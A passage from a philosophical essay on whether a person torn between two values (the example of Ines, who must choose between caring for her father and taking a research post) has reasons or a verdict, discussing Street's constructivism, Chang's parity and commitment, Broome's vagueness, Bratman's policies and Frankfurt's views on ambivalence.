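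She has, however, sincerely judged that she ought to have lunch, and nothing contradicts that judgment. So Levy considers whether it could give her reasons for the two dishes. Street's rule about necessary means, which Levy calls Ought Necessity, doesn't help, because soup isn't necessary for lunch when salad would do. The defender needs a principle about means that are sufficient but not necessary.

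According to one such principle, Ought Sufficiency, a person who ought to pursue an end has a reason for any act sufficient to achieve it. This would give the diner a reason for each dish, but it would also give people reasons they plainly seem to lack. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, someone ought to relieve her hunger. Eating would relieve it, and so would killing herself, but her hunger seems to give her no reason to kill herself. Defenders of the principle answer that she does have such a reason, but one so weak that mentioning it would be misleading.

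Levy leaves open whether this answer works in general, but argues that a constructivist can't use it. A person who enjoys her life judges that she has no reason to kill herself, and this may be one of her deepest judgments. When Beth's judgments about the chili and her health conflicted, Street sided with the deeper one. Ought Sufficiency would reverse that priority, since a faint judgment the person never consciously made would override a much deeper one. The defender might say that people who deny having any such reason only mean that they have no weighty one. That may be true of some people, but Broome rejects the principle itself, so he means it when he says there is no reason, and the objection needs only one such person.

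A modified version, Ought Sufficiency*, says that a sufficient means gives the person a reason unless she judges that she has no reason to take it. This removes the reason for suicide and respects the person's own view. Levy objects that nothing justifies making this exception for sufficient means but not for necessary ones. If it applied to necessary means too, a traveller who saw no reason to board a plane, because she didn't know that she had to fly, would lose her reason to be in Rome. Similarly, a person who saw no reason to kill herself would turn out not to have judged that she ought to relieve her hunger.

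This looks like the weakest step in the argument, because necessary and sufficient means do differ. An end can't be achieved without its necessary means, so a person who sees no reason at all to take them has arguably given up the end. Someone who rejects one sufficient means can still use another. A hungry person who refuses to end her hunger by killing herself still wants to stop being hungry, and she can have lunch instead. If a constructivist may treat the two kinds of means differently, the diner does have reasons after all, since she doesn't judge that there is no reason to order the soup.

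But the constructivist must also show that the modified principle is part of what it is to make a judgment, not just a sensible thing to believe. Street's way of avoiding hidden moral assumptions depends on this. A person could judge that she ought to have lunch, form no opinion about soup, and deny that her judgment commits her to anything about soup. She would still seem to be making a judgment about lunch.

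The last principle Levy considers is Ought Disjunction. The café serves only soup and salad, so having one or the other is necessary for having lunch there, and Ought Necessity does apply to that pair. Ought Disjunction adds that if a person ought to do one thing or another, she has a reason to do each. In Levy's counterexample, someone judges that, to get rid of her hunger, she ought either to have lunch or to kill herself. She may still see no reason to kill herself, and by the constructivist's own standards she then needn't have one.

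A less drastic example shows what goes wrong. In standard logic, a statement implies any "or" statement that includes it. If Ines ought to post a letter, it follows that she ought to post it or burn it, and Ought Disjunction would then imply that she has a reason to burn it. An "or" statement can be true because of just one of its halves, so its truth doesn't guarantee that there is a reason for the other.

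A constructivist could also accept the result and try to make it seem less strange. Street does this with people whose values are bizarre but coherent, such as someone who cares more about being thin than about staying alive. If long conversations showed that she was consistent and well informed and had no deeper value that counted against this one, Street suggests, we might end up telling her to go for it. Levy doesn't think this response extends to the diner, because the diner, unlike Street's eccentrics, isn't coherent. Telling her to go for it would mean telling her to skip a lunch that she herself thinks she ought to have. A constructivist can't dismiss the case as unrealistic either, because Street holds that a theory of value has to cope with hypothetical cases.

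### Whether the objection applies to Ines

Levy's argument depends on how little the diner values. Suppose she also judged, as most people do, that a dish's being tasty counts in favour of ordering it. She knows that the soup and the salad are both tasty, so consistency alone would give her a reason to order each, without any principle about sufficient means. She would still have these reasons after her two larger judgments collapsed. Levy has to suppose that she holds no such general view, or at least that she doesn't apply it here. His objection may well succeed against a person like that, but few people are like that when they choose lunch.

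Ines judges only that she has a pro tanto reason to stay and another to go. These judgments don't contradict each other, so both are genuine and both can give her reasons. She lacks only a fact about what she ought to do overall.

Whether Street can say this depends on what she means by valuing. Her definition concerns what it is for a fact to be *a* reason, which fits the reply, but many of her examples concern conclusive reasons. Greif reports the philosopher Michael Bratman's observation that Street states her principle about means in slightly different versions, some about conclusive reasons and others about reasons. If valuing something always meant judging that one had conclusive reason to pursue it, Ines would be in the diner's position, and so would anyone who valued both an early night and a long film. Street can't want that result, since she expects people to trade their values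 off against one another, which they couldn't do if they judged each one decisive. A reader's comment on *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* makes a similar point about the man with the diseased leg. The man can value having a whole body and so have a reason to refuse the operation, but his reason to live outweighs it.

The idea of scrutiny poses a subtler threat. On Street's theory, a value gives a person no reason if it fails scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values. Suppose scrutiny means checking that she can act on all her values together. Then Ines's love of research fails from the standpoint of her father's care, and her wish to care for him fails from the standpoint of research. Each value would eliminate the other, leaving Ines with as few reasons as the diner. So the reply works only if scrutiny requires something weaker, that her judgments not contradict each other,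 which is all that Street's two rules require.

Under strain, Ines might say, as people do, that she simply has to stay and simply has to go. She would then have made the diner's mistake, but she would still have the values that led her to it and the reasons they give her. It matters that Street discounts these two exaggerated judgments. As *Applications in Metaethics* reconstructs the rule Street uses for Beth, a person who judges that she has conclusive reason for an end has conclusive reason to take the necessary means, unless this conflicts with something she *more deeply* judges she has reason to do. If Ines's two judgments were genuine and equally deep, neither would conflict with a deeper one, so the rule would give her conclusive reason both to leave and not to leave. To avoid this, the exception would have to cover conflicts with equally deep judgments, and then the rule would give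 no verdict for Ines.

On the cautious reading, a claim is true only if every coherent resolution supports it. This seems to fit the reply because it withholds both verdicts, but whether it preserves Ines's reasons depends on how a resolution treats the losing value. If the resolution that keeps her at home drops the value she places on research, then the research gives her no reason to leave on that resolution, and it is indeterminate whether she has a reason to take the post. If the resolution only ranks that value lower, she still has the reason, but it is outweighed.

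| Claim about Ines | Resolutions that drop a value | Resolutions that rank the values |
|---|---|---|
| She has a reason to care for her father | true on one only | true on both |
| She has a reason to take the post | true on one only | true on both |
| She ought, overall, to care for her father | true on one only | true on one only |
| She ought, overall, to take the post | true on one only | true on one only |
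| She ought to do one or the other | true on both | true on both |

In her case, it is more natural to think of a resolution as ranking her values than as dropping some of them. A woman who stays home with her father doesn't usually stop valuing the career she gave up, and she would have reason to apply if the university advertised the post again after his death. If resolutions rank her values, the cautious reading supports the view that she keeps her reasons and lacks only a verdict. The method of maximal consistent subsets doesn't support that view on its own, because it resolves conflicts by dropping values.

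Levy thinks his problem also affects Korsgaard's theory, because on her account the acts of will that give people reasons must meet standards of coherence much like Street's. If so, Korsgaard should be able to give the same reply. A person torn between two practical identities can see a reason in each without willing two incompatible acts.

### How widely the gaps would spread

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* appeared in the *Journal of Value Inquiry* in 2019, and published replies to it are hard to find. In a 2025 critique of Street, Greif doesn't cite it but reaches a related and more sweeping conclusion. Levy argues that an unusually confused person would have no reasons, while Greif argues that on Street's theory there may be no fact about what anybody's reasons are.

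Greif objects to Street's rule that people should start from their strongest values. If this is a rule of scrutiny like the one about necessary means, anyone who breaks it isn't valuing at all. Joe cares more about his health than about smoking, but he starts from his love of smoking and lights a cigarette. He may be reasoning badly, but he clearly still values something. Greif adds that if breaking the rule meant Joe had stopped valuing, nobody could ever give one of their own values too little weight, but Street thinks people do. So the rule isn't part of what valuing is. Without it, the order in which a person considers her values is arbitrary, and there is no fact about what they imply, unless she has a view about the right order. Few people have ever thought about it.

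The conclusion is too broad, because order matters only where values conflict. Ines's wish to stay out of debt gives the same result whether she considers it first or last. Her reasons for and against leaving also survive, as long as scrutiny removes only contradictions. But if Greif's argument worked, there would be no fact about the right overall verdict in any conflict, even an easy one, such as whether Beth should eat the chili or whether a man who loves his job and also likes sleeping late should get up in the morning. A theory that gave no answer in such cases would be of little use.

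*Applications in Metaethics* discusses Street's answer, which is that a question about Joe's reasons is a question about Joe, and in an important sense Joe is the values he holds most strongly and centrally. Starting from those values therefore doesn't require a further value that he might lack. The handout objects that this relies on the claim that a person's reasons depend on who she is in this sense, which someone could reject while understanding the word "valuing". Barros offers constructivists a more explicit proposal, that an agent is the coherent set of her values. He wants partly to avoid a regress in Harry Frankfurt's theory, which identifies a person with her desires about which of her desires should move her. Critics asked what makes those higher desires hers. But Barros's proposal can't help Ines choose, because she has two coherent sets of values that are equally hers.

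So a constructivist who wants the theory to give Beth a verdict probably has to make a substantive assumption, that a person's deeper values have more authority over her than her shallower ones. The assumption is modest, but a theory that includes it is no longer purely formal. With this assumption, a person lacks a verdict only when neither the depth of her values nor her trade-off judgments settle the conflict, rather than whenever her values conflict. Ines has no verdict with or without it.

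## The view that committing to one option settles the matter

If nothing in Ines's standpoint tells her whether to stay with her father or take the post, she can still choose, and some philosophers think the right kind of choice would give her the answer. The best-known source for this idea is Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1945), which describes a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the fighting of 1940, and his mother, who had fallen out with his father, lived for her remaining son. He could stay with her or try to reach England and join the Free French Forces. Staying would certainly help his mother, whereas leaving might help a whole nation but might also leave him stuck in a Spanish camp or a desk job.

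Sartre argued that no principle could decide for the student. The command to love one's neighbour doesn't specify whether the neighbour is a mother or a fellow soldier. He couldn't go by the strength of his feelings either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Even picking an adviser would be a way of deciding, since he would know roughly what each one would tell him. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

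The point about feelings goes too far, since people learn much about what they care about from how they have acted before. But if the student, like Ines, has looked and found nothing that favors one option over the other, Sartre's answer relies on what critics call radical choice, a choice that rests on no prior value and itself makes one option right.

### Taylor's objection

Charles Taylor replied to Sartre in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that Sartre's student is torn because his mother's need and his country's defeat already make claims on him. If his choice created those claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void, or give himself an equally painful dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream. He can do neither, so some things must matter to him before he chooses. Taylor accepted that a person may have to choose between two such claims with nothing further to go on,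 but he denied that this kind of choice could create the claims themselves.

Even a Humean constructivist, who rejects realism about value, can accept this objection, because Ines valued caring for her father and doing the research before she had to choose between them. Taylor's argument therefore refutes the idea that choice creates all of a person's reasons, but not the more modest idea that choice can create some reasons when the others leave a question open.

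The philosopher Ruth Chang has worked out the modest idea in detail for hard choices, in which each option is better in some respect but neither is better overall. Her account starts from a claim about how such options compare.

### Why the options are not equally good

If Ines's options were exactly equal, she could toss a coin. But the choir in the town abroad already suggested that they aren't equal, because it made going slightly more attractive without settling her choice. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. In their edited collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz trace its current use to the philosopher Joseph Raz.

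If the university added £5,000 a year to Ines's research budget, the post would improve but, as with the choir, she would be as torn as before. So the original post wasn't exactly as good as staying, or the extra money would have made it the better option. If neither option is better than the other, none of the three usual comparisons (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

A realist about value can reply that one option really is a little better and that Ines can't detect such a small difference, but a Humean constructivist can't say this, since nothing in Ines's standpoint favours either option.

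Raz concluded that such options can't be compared. Chang disagrees in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to be the better creative artist, and they don't seem equally good. But we can compare Mozart with a hopeless artist in Michelangelo's field, and Mozart is better. If that artist improved a little at a time, he could eventually become as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no single small improvement could make him incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

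The argument works the same way for Ines. A one-term post with no laboratory would clearly be worse than staying, and a series of small improvements would turn it into the post she has been offered. But the argument resembles a familiar puzzle about vague words. Adding one hair never seems to turn a bald man into one who isn't bald, yet adding enough hairs does.

### How a commitment creates a reason

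Neither option would be a mistake for Ines if they are on a par, but parity alone doesn't settle which she should choose. Chang thinks she can go further by committing to one of them, in the sense explained in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013). The paper's main example is Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a theatre ticket. You have no general reason to pay for strangers' evenings out, and probably no reason to pay for Harry's if he is the barista you chat with every morning. But if you have committed yourself to him as a partner, you may well have a reason to buy him the ticket, and even to give him a kidney.

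For Chang, committing to Harry means willing that his interests be reasons for you. She compares this to stipulating the meaning of a word. A lecturer can declare that "glig" describes papers that are clear, interesting and insightful, and from then on it does in her own usage. This kind of commitment differs from a promise, which someone else must be aware of, because a person can commit to a partner, or to writing a book, without telling anyone. It need not be a conscious decision either, since people sometimes discover that they committed themselves some time ago.

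Chang calls the reasons people create in this way "voluntarist" and all others, such as the reason not to cause needless suffering, "given". Given reasons take priority in two ways. A person can create a voluntarist reason only when her given reasons "run out", which happens when they favour neither option and don't make them equal, or when they favour one option by an indeterminate amount. And a voluntarist reason can never reverse what the given reasons favour. Suppose a cancer researcher is close to finishing a vaccine, and donating a kidney would ruin her chances. Her given reasons favour keeping the kidney by an indeterminate amount. If she commits to Harry, his need becomes a stronger reason to donate, but she still ought to keep the kidney.

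On this theory, what Ines ought to do can depend on what she commits to. Suppose her given reasons for staying and for going are on a par, and she puts herself behind the research. Finishing that work then becomes a further reason to go, so she has most reason to go. If she had put herself behind her father's care instead, she would have had most reason to stay. Until she commits, neither option is the one she ought to choose.

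*Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang 2009) argues that this explains why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving, when their psychology and circumstances don't seem enough to explain the difference. It also implies that nobody else can make the commitment for Ines. Chang holds that stipulated reasons apply only to the person who stipulates them, since otherwise one person could make something a reason for Ines while another made it no reason for her. Her brother can advise her to stay, but he can't make staying what she ought to do by willing it. Chang has since applied the same idea to AI systems that advise people.

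### Parity or vagueness

John Broome, in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, denies that parity exists. He thinks that when neither of two options is definitely better and they aren't definitely equal, the word "better" is vague. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples definitely aren't, but it is unclear whether some colours in the middle are redder. He then takes Sartre's student and keeps the option of staying at home the same while varying the option of leaving, from an easy crossing and a useful role to a dangerous journey that will probably fail. Leaving is definitely better at the first end and definitely worse at the other, and in between it is unclear whether it is better.

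Broome explains vagueness through sharpenings, which are exact ways of drawing a vague word's boundary. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. The cautious reading of Ines's conflict has the same form, with coherent resolutions in place of sharpenings. Each sharpening of "better" would fix exactly how much her father's care matters to her compared with the research.

The first of Broome's two arguments about comparisons in general uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Suppose a range of posts were on a par with staying, and the range had blurred edges. For a post near the upper edge, staying would definitely not be better than going, but it would be unclear whether going was better than staying. Going would then have the stronger claim to be better, and it is hard to see why that wouldn't make it definitely better. If it always does, no options can be on a par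 when "better" is vague.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to this principle, which Broome accepts. Elson prefers holidays in large countries to those in other countries, and has no other preference about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. By the principle, France must definitely be better, and therefore definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way shows that France definitely isn't large, a contradiction. Broome replies that few natural comparisons work like this one, so the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

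Broome's second argument doesn't need the principle. If it is vague whether Ines's post is better than staying, the extra £5,000 makes "going is better" true on more sharpenings than before, which fits the feeling that the money brings the post closer to being better. If the post and staying are on a par, the money seems to bring the post no closer. He grants that the gradual improvement could have other explanations, so he counts this as evidence against parity, not proof.

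Chang replies, as she did in *The Possibility of Parity*, that people can resolve vagueness by stipulation and lose nothing of substance. If it is unclear whether a man counts as tall for a basketball team, the coach can set a minimum height. But Ines can't resolve her difficulty by stipulating that "better" applies to going, because she would still want to know whether to go.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because the stakes may explain the difference. People may resist arbitrary answers whenever a lot depends on the answer, whether or not the question is vague. For example, "able to make her own decisions" is plainly vague, yet few doctors would be happy to toss a coin to decide whether a borderline patient fits that description.

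The dispute matters for commitment because, on Chang's view, a commitment can't overturn given reasons. Suppose Broome is right and Ines commits to going. Whichever option is better on a given sharpening was better before she committed and is still better afterward, so her commitment doesn't make it any clearer what she ought to do.

| Claim about Ines | If the options are on a par | If it is vague which is better |
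|---|---|---|
| Staying is better | false | unclear |
| Going is better | false | unclear |
| One option is at least as good as the other | false | definitely true |
| Once she commits to going, she has most reason to go | true | as unclear as before |

Someone who agrees with Broome but thinks that commitments matter could adopt the looser rule that a commitment counts whenever neither option is definitely better. Chang's theory would then no longer need parity, but commitments would sometimes reverse what the given reasons favoured on a particular sharpening.

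### Policies about weights

Michael Bratman, a philosopher best known for his work on planning, doesn't rely on parity either. In essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), he observes that people's judgments about what is valuable often leave open how much weight to give each thing. They can then adopt a policy about the weights. For instance, someone may think that a life with wine and a life without it are both good, and adopt a policy of giving the pleasures of wine no weight. She needn't think that her values require this policy or that others should adopt it.

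Ines could adopt the policy that her father's care counts for more than her career while he is alive. This would be the kind of trade-off judgment sought in Street's first strategy, except that Ines would be adopting it rather than discovering that she already had it. She could also apply the policy to later decisions, such as whether to accept a month's visit if the university offered one. For Bratman, policies like this matter partly because they let a person organise her life over years without reopening every question each morning.

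Chang argues that commitments are not policies. She describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband and makes a point of disregarding his interests, but is still committed to him. If that description makes sense, a person can have a commitment without a matching policy. But the example doesn't show that policies are the wrong account, because one could also say that the wife used to be committed and now feels guilty, or that she has two conflicting policies. For Ines, the main difference between the accounts is that on Chang's she makes a new reason by an act of will, while on Bratman's she settles how much her existing reasons will count.

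### Many ideal selves

Before choosing, Ines might want to know what she would choose if she were better informed. Many philosophers who tie reasons to a person's own attitudes think her reasons depend on what she would want if she knew every relevant fact and made no mistakes in reasoning. If there were only one such ideal version of Ines, that version's choice could decide the matter.

But there may be several, because the order in which a person learns things can change her. Suppose Ines first learns in vivid detail what nursing a parent to the end of his life is like. By the time she learns about the laboratory, she finds ambition a little empty. Suppose instead that she learns about the research first, becomes absorbed in it, and comes to think other people could do the nursing equally well. Each version of Ines ends up knowing everything the other knows, and neither has reasoned badly,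 but they disagree about what she should do. Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She doubted that one person could take in everything about all the lives open to her and judge them fairly, because learning about some lives changes the person who has to judge the rest.

Ines could follow whichever ideal self is most like her present self, but she consulted ideal selves because she didn't fully trust her present outlook. The result of a vote among them would depend on how many ways of reflecting we counted, and nothing about Ines fixes that number. Or she could decide for herself which of them to trust. They all have full information and coherent values, so she can't make a mistake by those standards, though it sounds odd to let the least informed Ines decide.

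The last option gives the choice back to her. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) similarly concludes that a person can't spend her life trying to approximate whoever she would become under ideal conditions, and that she has to actively create herself, often in her actual circumstances.

This partly supports the case for commitment, since a person also has to settle how to reflect, and so more reflection won't always make commitment unnecessary. But it doesn't show that committing creates reasons. Ines's ideal selves might agree on much, including that she shouldn't turn down the post and then leave her father to a hired carer. Where they disagree, she may have to choose without her choice making either of them right.

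### Whether a choice can justify itself

Suppose somebody asks Ines why she should go, and she answers that she has decided to. That seems to give no reason, since she could have said the same about staying. Bratman himself argued similarly in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that a person who foolishly intends to do something doesn't gain a reason to do it just because she intends it.

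Chang can say that the question misdescribes Ines's reason. When Ines commits to the research, her reason to go is still the research, with its colleagues and its unfinished problems. Her commitment gives the research additional force as a reason. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that a power to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious. She rejects the usual explanations, which appeal to the norms of a practice, to general principles or to the interests the power serves.

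Promises may seem to make the power less mysterious, because a person can give herself a reason to hand over £10 by promising to. But as Elson points out in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, promising changes the facts, since a new promise now exists. Chang makes the bolder claim that the will can change how much the same facts count. She restricts this power to cases where given reasons run out, so nobody can use it to create a good reason to commit murder. Elson observes that this restriction won't satisfy people who doubt that anyone can create reasons like this at all.

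The restriction makes the objection less serious. Going was permissible before Ines committed to it, so her commitment doesn't have to justify going, only make it preferable to staying. But it is still puzzling that her commitment also makes staying a mistake. If she commits on Monday evening to going and then stays, Chang's theory implies that she has acted against her reasons, although staying would have been fine that morning and only her will has changed since.

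### Whether a commitment binds

Since Ines made her commitment by an act of will, she can presumably undo it the same way. Chang accepts that commitments can begin and end at will, and she thinks this describes what people often call falling out of love. But she denies that leaving one is therefore trivial, because the reasons for making it may persist and other people may have come to rely on it. A person who withdraws may owe them something, even alimony. By contrast, a teenager can drop a commitment to a distant celebrity with almost no consequences, which seems right.

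These difficulties are real, but merely choosing an option would produce most of them too. If Ines moves abroad without any inner commitment, the university will still rely on her and her father will still have found other help. The difficulties explain why leaving is hard, but they don't show that the commitment itself gives her any reason not to withdraw it. A promise to herself wouldn't obviously give her one either. Chang cites another paper by Rosati, who distinguishes breaking a promise to oneself to stop smoking from changing one's mind about whether to hold oneself to it, and only the first is a failure to keep the promise.

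Even so, committing to an option differs from just picking it. Suppose Ines has decided to go, and then her father's town offers carers a small allowance. If she only picked one of two options on a par, she is as free to stay as before. If she committed to going, her commitment gave her a new reason to go, which the allowance may not outweigh. So a commitment can protect her choice from minor changes in her circumstances, though not from a change in her own will. Bratman's policies offer somewhat more stability, because he thinks people have reason not to keep reconsidering their plans without cause. But that reason is also weak when she has cause, such as finding that she hates the work.

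### What continued deliberation shows

Chang also argues that people really do create reasons. People often keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better, and this doesn't seem irrational. It would seem irrational if they had concluded that one option was better or that the two were exactly equal. Chang's explanation is that deliberating includes making new reasons as well as weighing existing ones, so it can still be useful when the existing reasons don't settle the choice.

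Elson doubts that this kind of deliberation is special to hard choices. When planning a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance but kept searching, expecting to buy the same policy in the end. He did buy it, and the extra search made him more confident that he wasn't wasting money. He also imagines a prisoner who is certain that hitting a guard with a flowerpot would be better than locking him in the bathroom. If she has to wait an hour for her chance, she can sensibly spend it going over the plan. Conversely, a shopper who finds one bunch of bananas riper and the other bigger shouldn't agonise, although neither is better overall. If these examples are right, whether to keep deliberating depends on whether the possible benefit is worth the time and effort.

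Elson prefers Broome's account, on which acting rationally still means acting for what one takes to be the strongest reasons, although it is often indeterminate which reasons are strongest. He thinks some apparent deliberation is just puzzlement. If most people were asked to pick out the shortest tall man in a crowded room, they would hesitate for a while and then settle on somebody, without creating any reasons.

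Elson's examples are persuasive, but in each one the person still has something to find out, confirm or plan. Chang's argument is strongest for someone who has nothing left to learn, and it is hard to say whether further deliberation would be sensible for that person. So Elson has shown that ordinary deliberation is poor evidence for a power to create reasons, but not that people lack this power. Chang's main evidence for it, the special reasons people have within committed relationships, doesn't depend on how they deliberate.

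### Commitment as a new value

A Humean constructivist can perhaps explain commitment without any special power of the will. If Ines comes to judge that the research matters more to her than caring for her father herself, her standpoint changes, and so does what follows from it. Chang suggests in a footnote that at least one important kind of valuing may at heart be willing something to be a reason. If so, the two accounts of commitment describe much the same event.

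Elson sketches a similar view for people who think that all reasons come from desires. On this view, a person can change her reasons by changing what she desires. She does this through ordinary causes, such as hypnosis or thinking vividly about industrial farming to stop wanting meat, and the results can be unpredictable. This removes the mystery about how the will creates reasons, because the will only has to influence what she cares about.

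But it also weakens Chang's limits. Elson considers a smoker who has most reason to quit but makes himself dread withdrawal until he no longer wants to quit. He ought not to have done that, but once his desires have changed enough, he has most reason to go on smoking. Chang would say that he still has most reason to quit, if his given reasons favour it. A constructivist can recover part of her restriction by testing a new judgment against the person's other values. If Beth suddenly decided that chili mattered more than a long life, most of her other values would count against that judgment, and on Street's theory the deeper values would prevail. No deeper value opposes Ines's new judgment, whichever of her original values it favours, because neither is deeper than the other. So commitment would be most effective where Chang thinks it should be. But someone who changed enough of her values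 could escape this limit, whereas on Chang's view no amount of willing changes a person's given reasons.

On the constructivist's view, there is no fact yet about which of Ines's values should come first, so she may be able to form the new judgment even though she knows she has no more grounds for it than for its opposite. People can't usually make themselves believe that it is raining, but there is already a fact about the weather. Ines is more like a novelist whose story left open whether the detective had a sister. The novelist can give him one in the next book, as long as the earlier books don't rule it out. Readers can then truly say that he has a sister, although there was no fact about it before the book appeared.

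Ines's new judgment therefore gives her a verdict only once she has made it, so it can't guide her beforehand on which way she ought to commit. The judgment also has to involve a real change in what she cares about. If she tosses a coin and packs her bags while caring about both things exactly as before, she has acted, but her standpoint hasn't changed in the way that would make going what she ought to do.

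The constructivist can also answer the worry that she could revoke her commitment the next day. She could, because almost nothing else in her life would depend on it yet, and her reasons would then change back. After five years abroad, her friendships, habits and plans would support her research and depend on it, so research would have become her deeper value in Street's sense. Those connections would then bind her to the commitment. The same would happen if she stayed, and experiments suggest that people come to prefer what they have chosen. So if she felt sure years later that she had chosen well, that wouldn't show that the other choice would have been a mistake.

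## The view that a conflict can remain unresolved without irrationality

Ines can make a new judgment about which of her values comes first, but nothing so far shows that she has to. She could take the post, go on caring about nursing her father as much as before, and never conclude that the research mattered more. She would break neither of Street's two rules, which require only that she take the necessary means to her ends and not contradict herself about her reasons. Some philosophers nevertheless think that a person who stays divided is irrational or unwell, and some decision theorists think that her unsettled preferences could lead her knowingly into a loss.

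### Frankfurt's case for wholeheartedness

Harry Frankfurt made the best-known case against staying divided in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), where he described ambivalence as a disease of the will and wholeheartedness as its healthy opposite. In his sense, a person is ambivalent only if her reflective attitudes conflict, including her attitudes to her own desires, and she identifies with both sides. An addict who hates his addiction is not ambivalent, because he is entirely on the side of giving up the drug even though he feels a strong pull towards it. According to Brunero's *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Frankfurt added that an ambivalent person neither prefers one alternative nor likes them equally. This fits Ines, whose options failed the small-improvement test for equality.

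Frankfurt held that being rational means not defeating oneself. Someone with contradictory beliefs defeats herself in thought, and an ambivalent person does so in action, because her divided will keeps her from pursuing her goals effectively. He attributed this to "a sort of incoherent greed", a futile wish to have things both ways. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) argued that people's ability to stand back and judge their own minds makes them prone to ambivalence and to a nagging dissatisfaction with themselves, and exposes them to disorders that can be seriously disabling.

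Frankfurt also conceded that sometimes it is only reasonable for a person to feel drawn in several directions, and that accepting this can be wise. But he regarded ambivalence as a necessary evil even then. So he might not have urged Ines to make up her mind about her values, but he would have said that something was wrong with her condition.

### Replies from defenders of ambivalence

Brunero uses the example of Sally to consider whether ambivalence is irrational. She would find a career in academic philosophy fulfilling but also wants plenty of money to give to charity, which she could earn in Silicon Valley. Sally could choose philosophy and succeed at it while still having mixed feelings, so it is an exaggeration to say that ambivalence gets people nowhere. She might succeed more easily if she were wholehearted. Brunero grants this for the sake of argument but notes that it is an empirical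 question.

But that would make her irrational only if rationality required people to take the most effective means to their ends, and it doesn't. A professor who wants more graduate students in his classes might attract them fastest by promising good grades, but he isn't irrational if he chooses a slower way. Similarly, if Sally's concern for charity slows her career, the reason may be that she cares about more than her career. Rationality does require people to take the necessary means to their ends. If Ines decided to go abroad but didn't apply for the visa she needed, she would be irrational for not applying, rather than for being ambivalent, since many ambivalent people do apply.

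This answers only one of the complaints about ambivalence. *In Praise of Ambivalence* (Coates, 2023) lists two others. One is that ambivalent people can't resolve their wills in the way autonomy requires. The other is that they can't fully affirm their lives and choices, which deprives them of a source of meaning.

Michael Bratman has developed a version of the complaint about autonomy. He thinks a person governs her own life only if there is an answer to where she stands, and that there is no answer if she intends two things she knows to be incompatible. This seems right about intentions. If Ines signs the university's contract and also promises the district nurse that she will be at home every evening, she has no settled plan to act on. Brunero objects that if the argument works for incompatible intentions, it also implies that ambivalent people have a weighty reason to resolve their ambivalence,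 although there may be nothing wrong with being ambivalent. Bratman could reply that intentions and values differ. Once Ines has decided to go, there is an answer to where she stands on going, whether or not she has ranked the two things she values.

The complaint about affirmation is harder to dismiss, since an ambivalent Ines probably couldn't say without reservation that she was glad she went. But her reservation would be about a real loss. To be glad without reservation, she would have to stop caring about something she still thinks matters, and it isn't obvious that this would make her life more meaningful.

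Resolving the conflict might even make Ines worse off. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *In Defense of Ambivalence* that wholeheartedness isn't an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to wellbeing. If Ines goes abroad still wishing she could nurse her father, she will probably call more often, fly home sooner when he is ill, and keep more of a relationship she values.

The suffering that worried Frankfurt may also come from handling ambivalence badly. Brunero cites the philosopher David Velleman, who traces the neurosis of Freud's patient the "Rat Man" largely to how the patient dealt with his ambivalence. If so, people may be able to learn to handle it better. In *The Moral Virtue of Doublemindedness*, Beggs counts a settled ability to deliberate and act well while morally conflicted as a virtue, though he accepts that a person who acts in this way still suffers a moral loss.

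### Values that contradict each other and values that cannot all be realised

Frankfurt's comparison with contradictory beliefs is the weakest part of his argument. If a historian believes both that a king signed a treaty and that he didn't, one of her beliefs must be false. But when Ines values both her father's care and the research, neither value has to be mistaken. The two conflict only because of where her father lives and where the university is. If the university opened a laboratory in his town, she could have both without changing her values.

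This kind of conflict is contingent because it depends on the facts, whereas an essential conflict would remain whatever the facts were. Suppose Ines values nursing her father herself, but also values his being spared the indignity of having his child nurse him. No possible arrangement would fully satisfy both values. On this view, Ines can keep both without being irrational, although it may seem that she, like the historian, must give up one of the two.

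Patricia Marino rejects this conclusion in *On essentially conflicting desires*. She argues that desires are inconsistent when it is impossible to fulfil them all, rather than when they have the form "a and not-a". She also argues that essential conflicts are common and no worse for a person than contingent ones. In *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self* (2011), she defends inconsistent values against Frankfurt's criticism.

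An example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, which Brunero retells, supports Marino's view. A woman who hoped to chair her department loses to a good friend who also wanted the honour. She is glad that he won and sorry that she didn't. If a department can have only one chair, her hopes for herself and for him could not both have been satisfied, yet her mixed feelings are sensible. She is in the same practical position as someone whose conflict is contingent, because each has reasons on both sides and must do without something she values.

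Contradictory judgments about reasons, like those of Levy's diner, are different, because at least one of them has to go.

| What Ines has | Example | Must she give something up to be coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the facts prevent her from realising together | Her father's care and the post | No |
| Values that nobody could ever realise together | Nursing him herself and sparing him that indignity | No, if Marino is right |
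| Contradictory judgments | His need is a reason to stay, and it is no reason to stay | Yes |
| Incompatible intentions | To move abroad and to be at home every evening | Yes |

### The money pump

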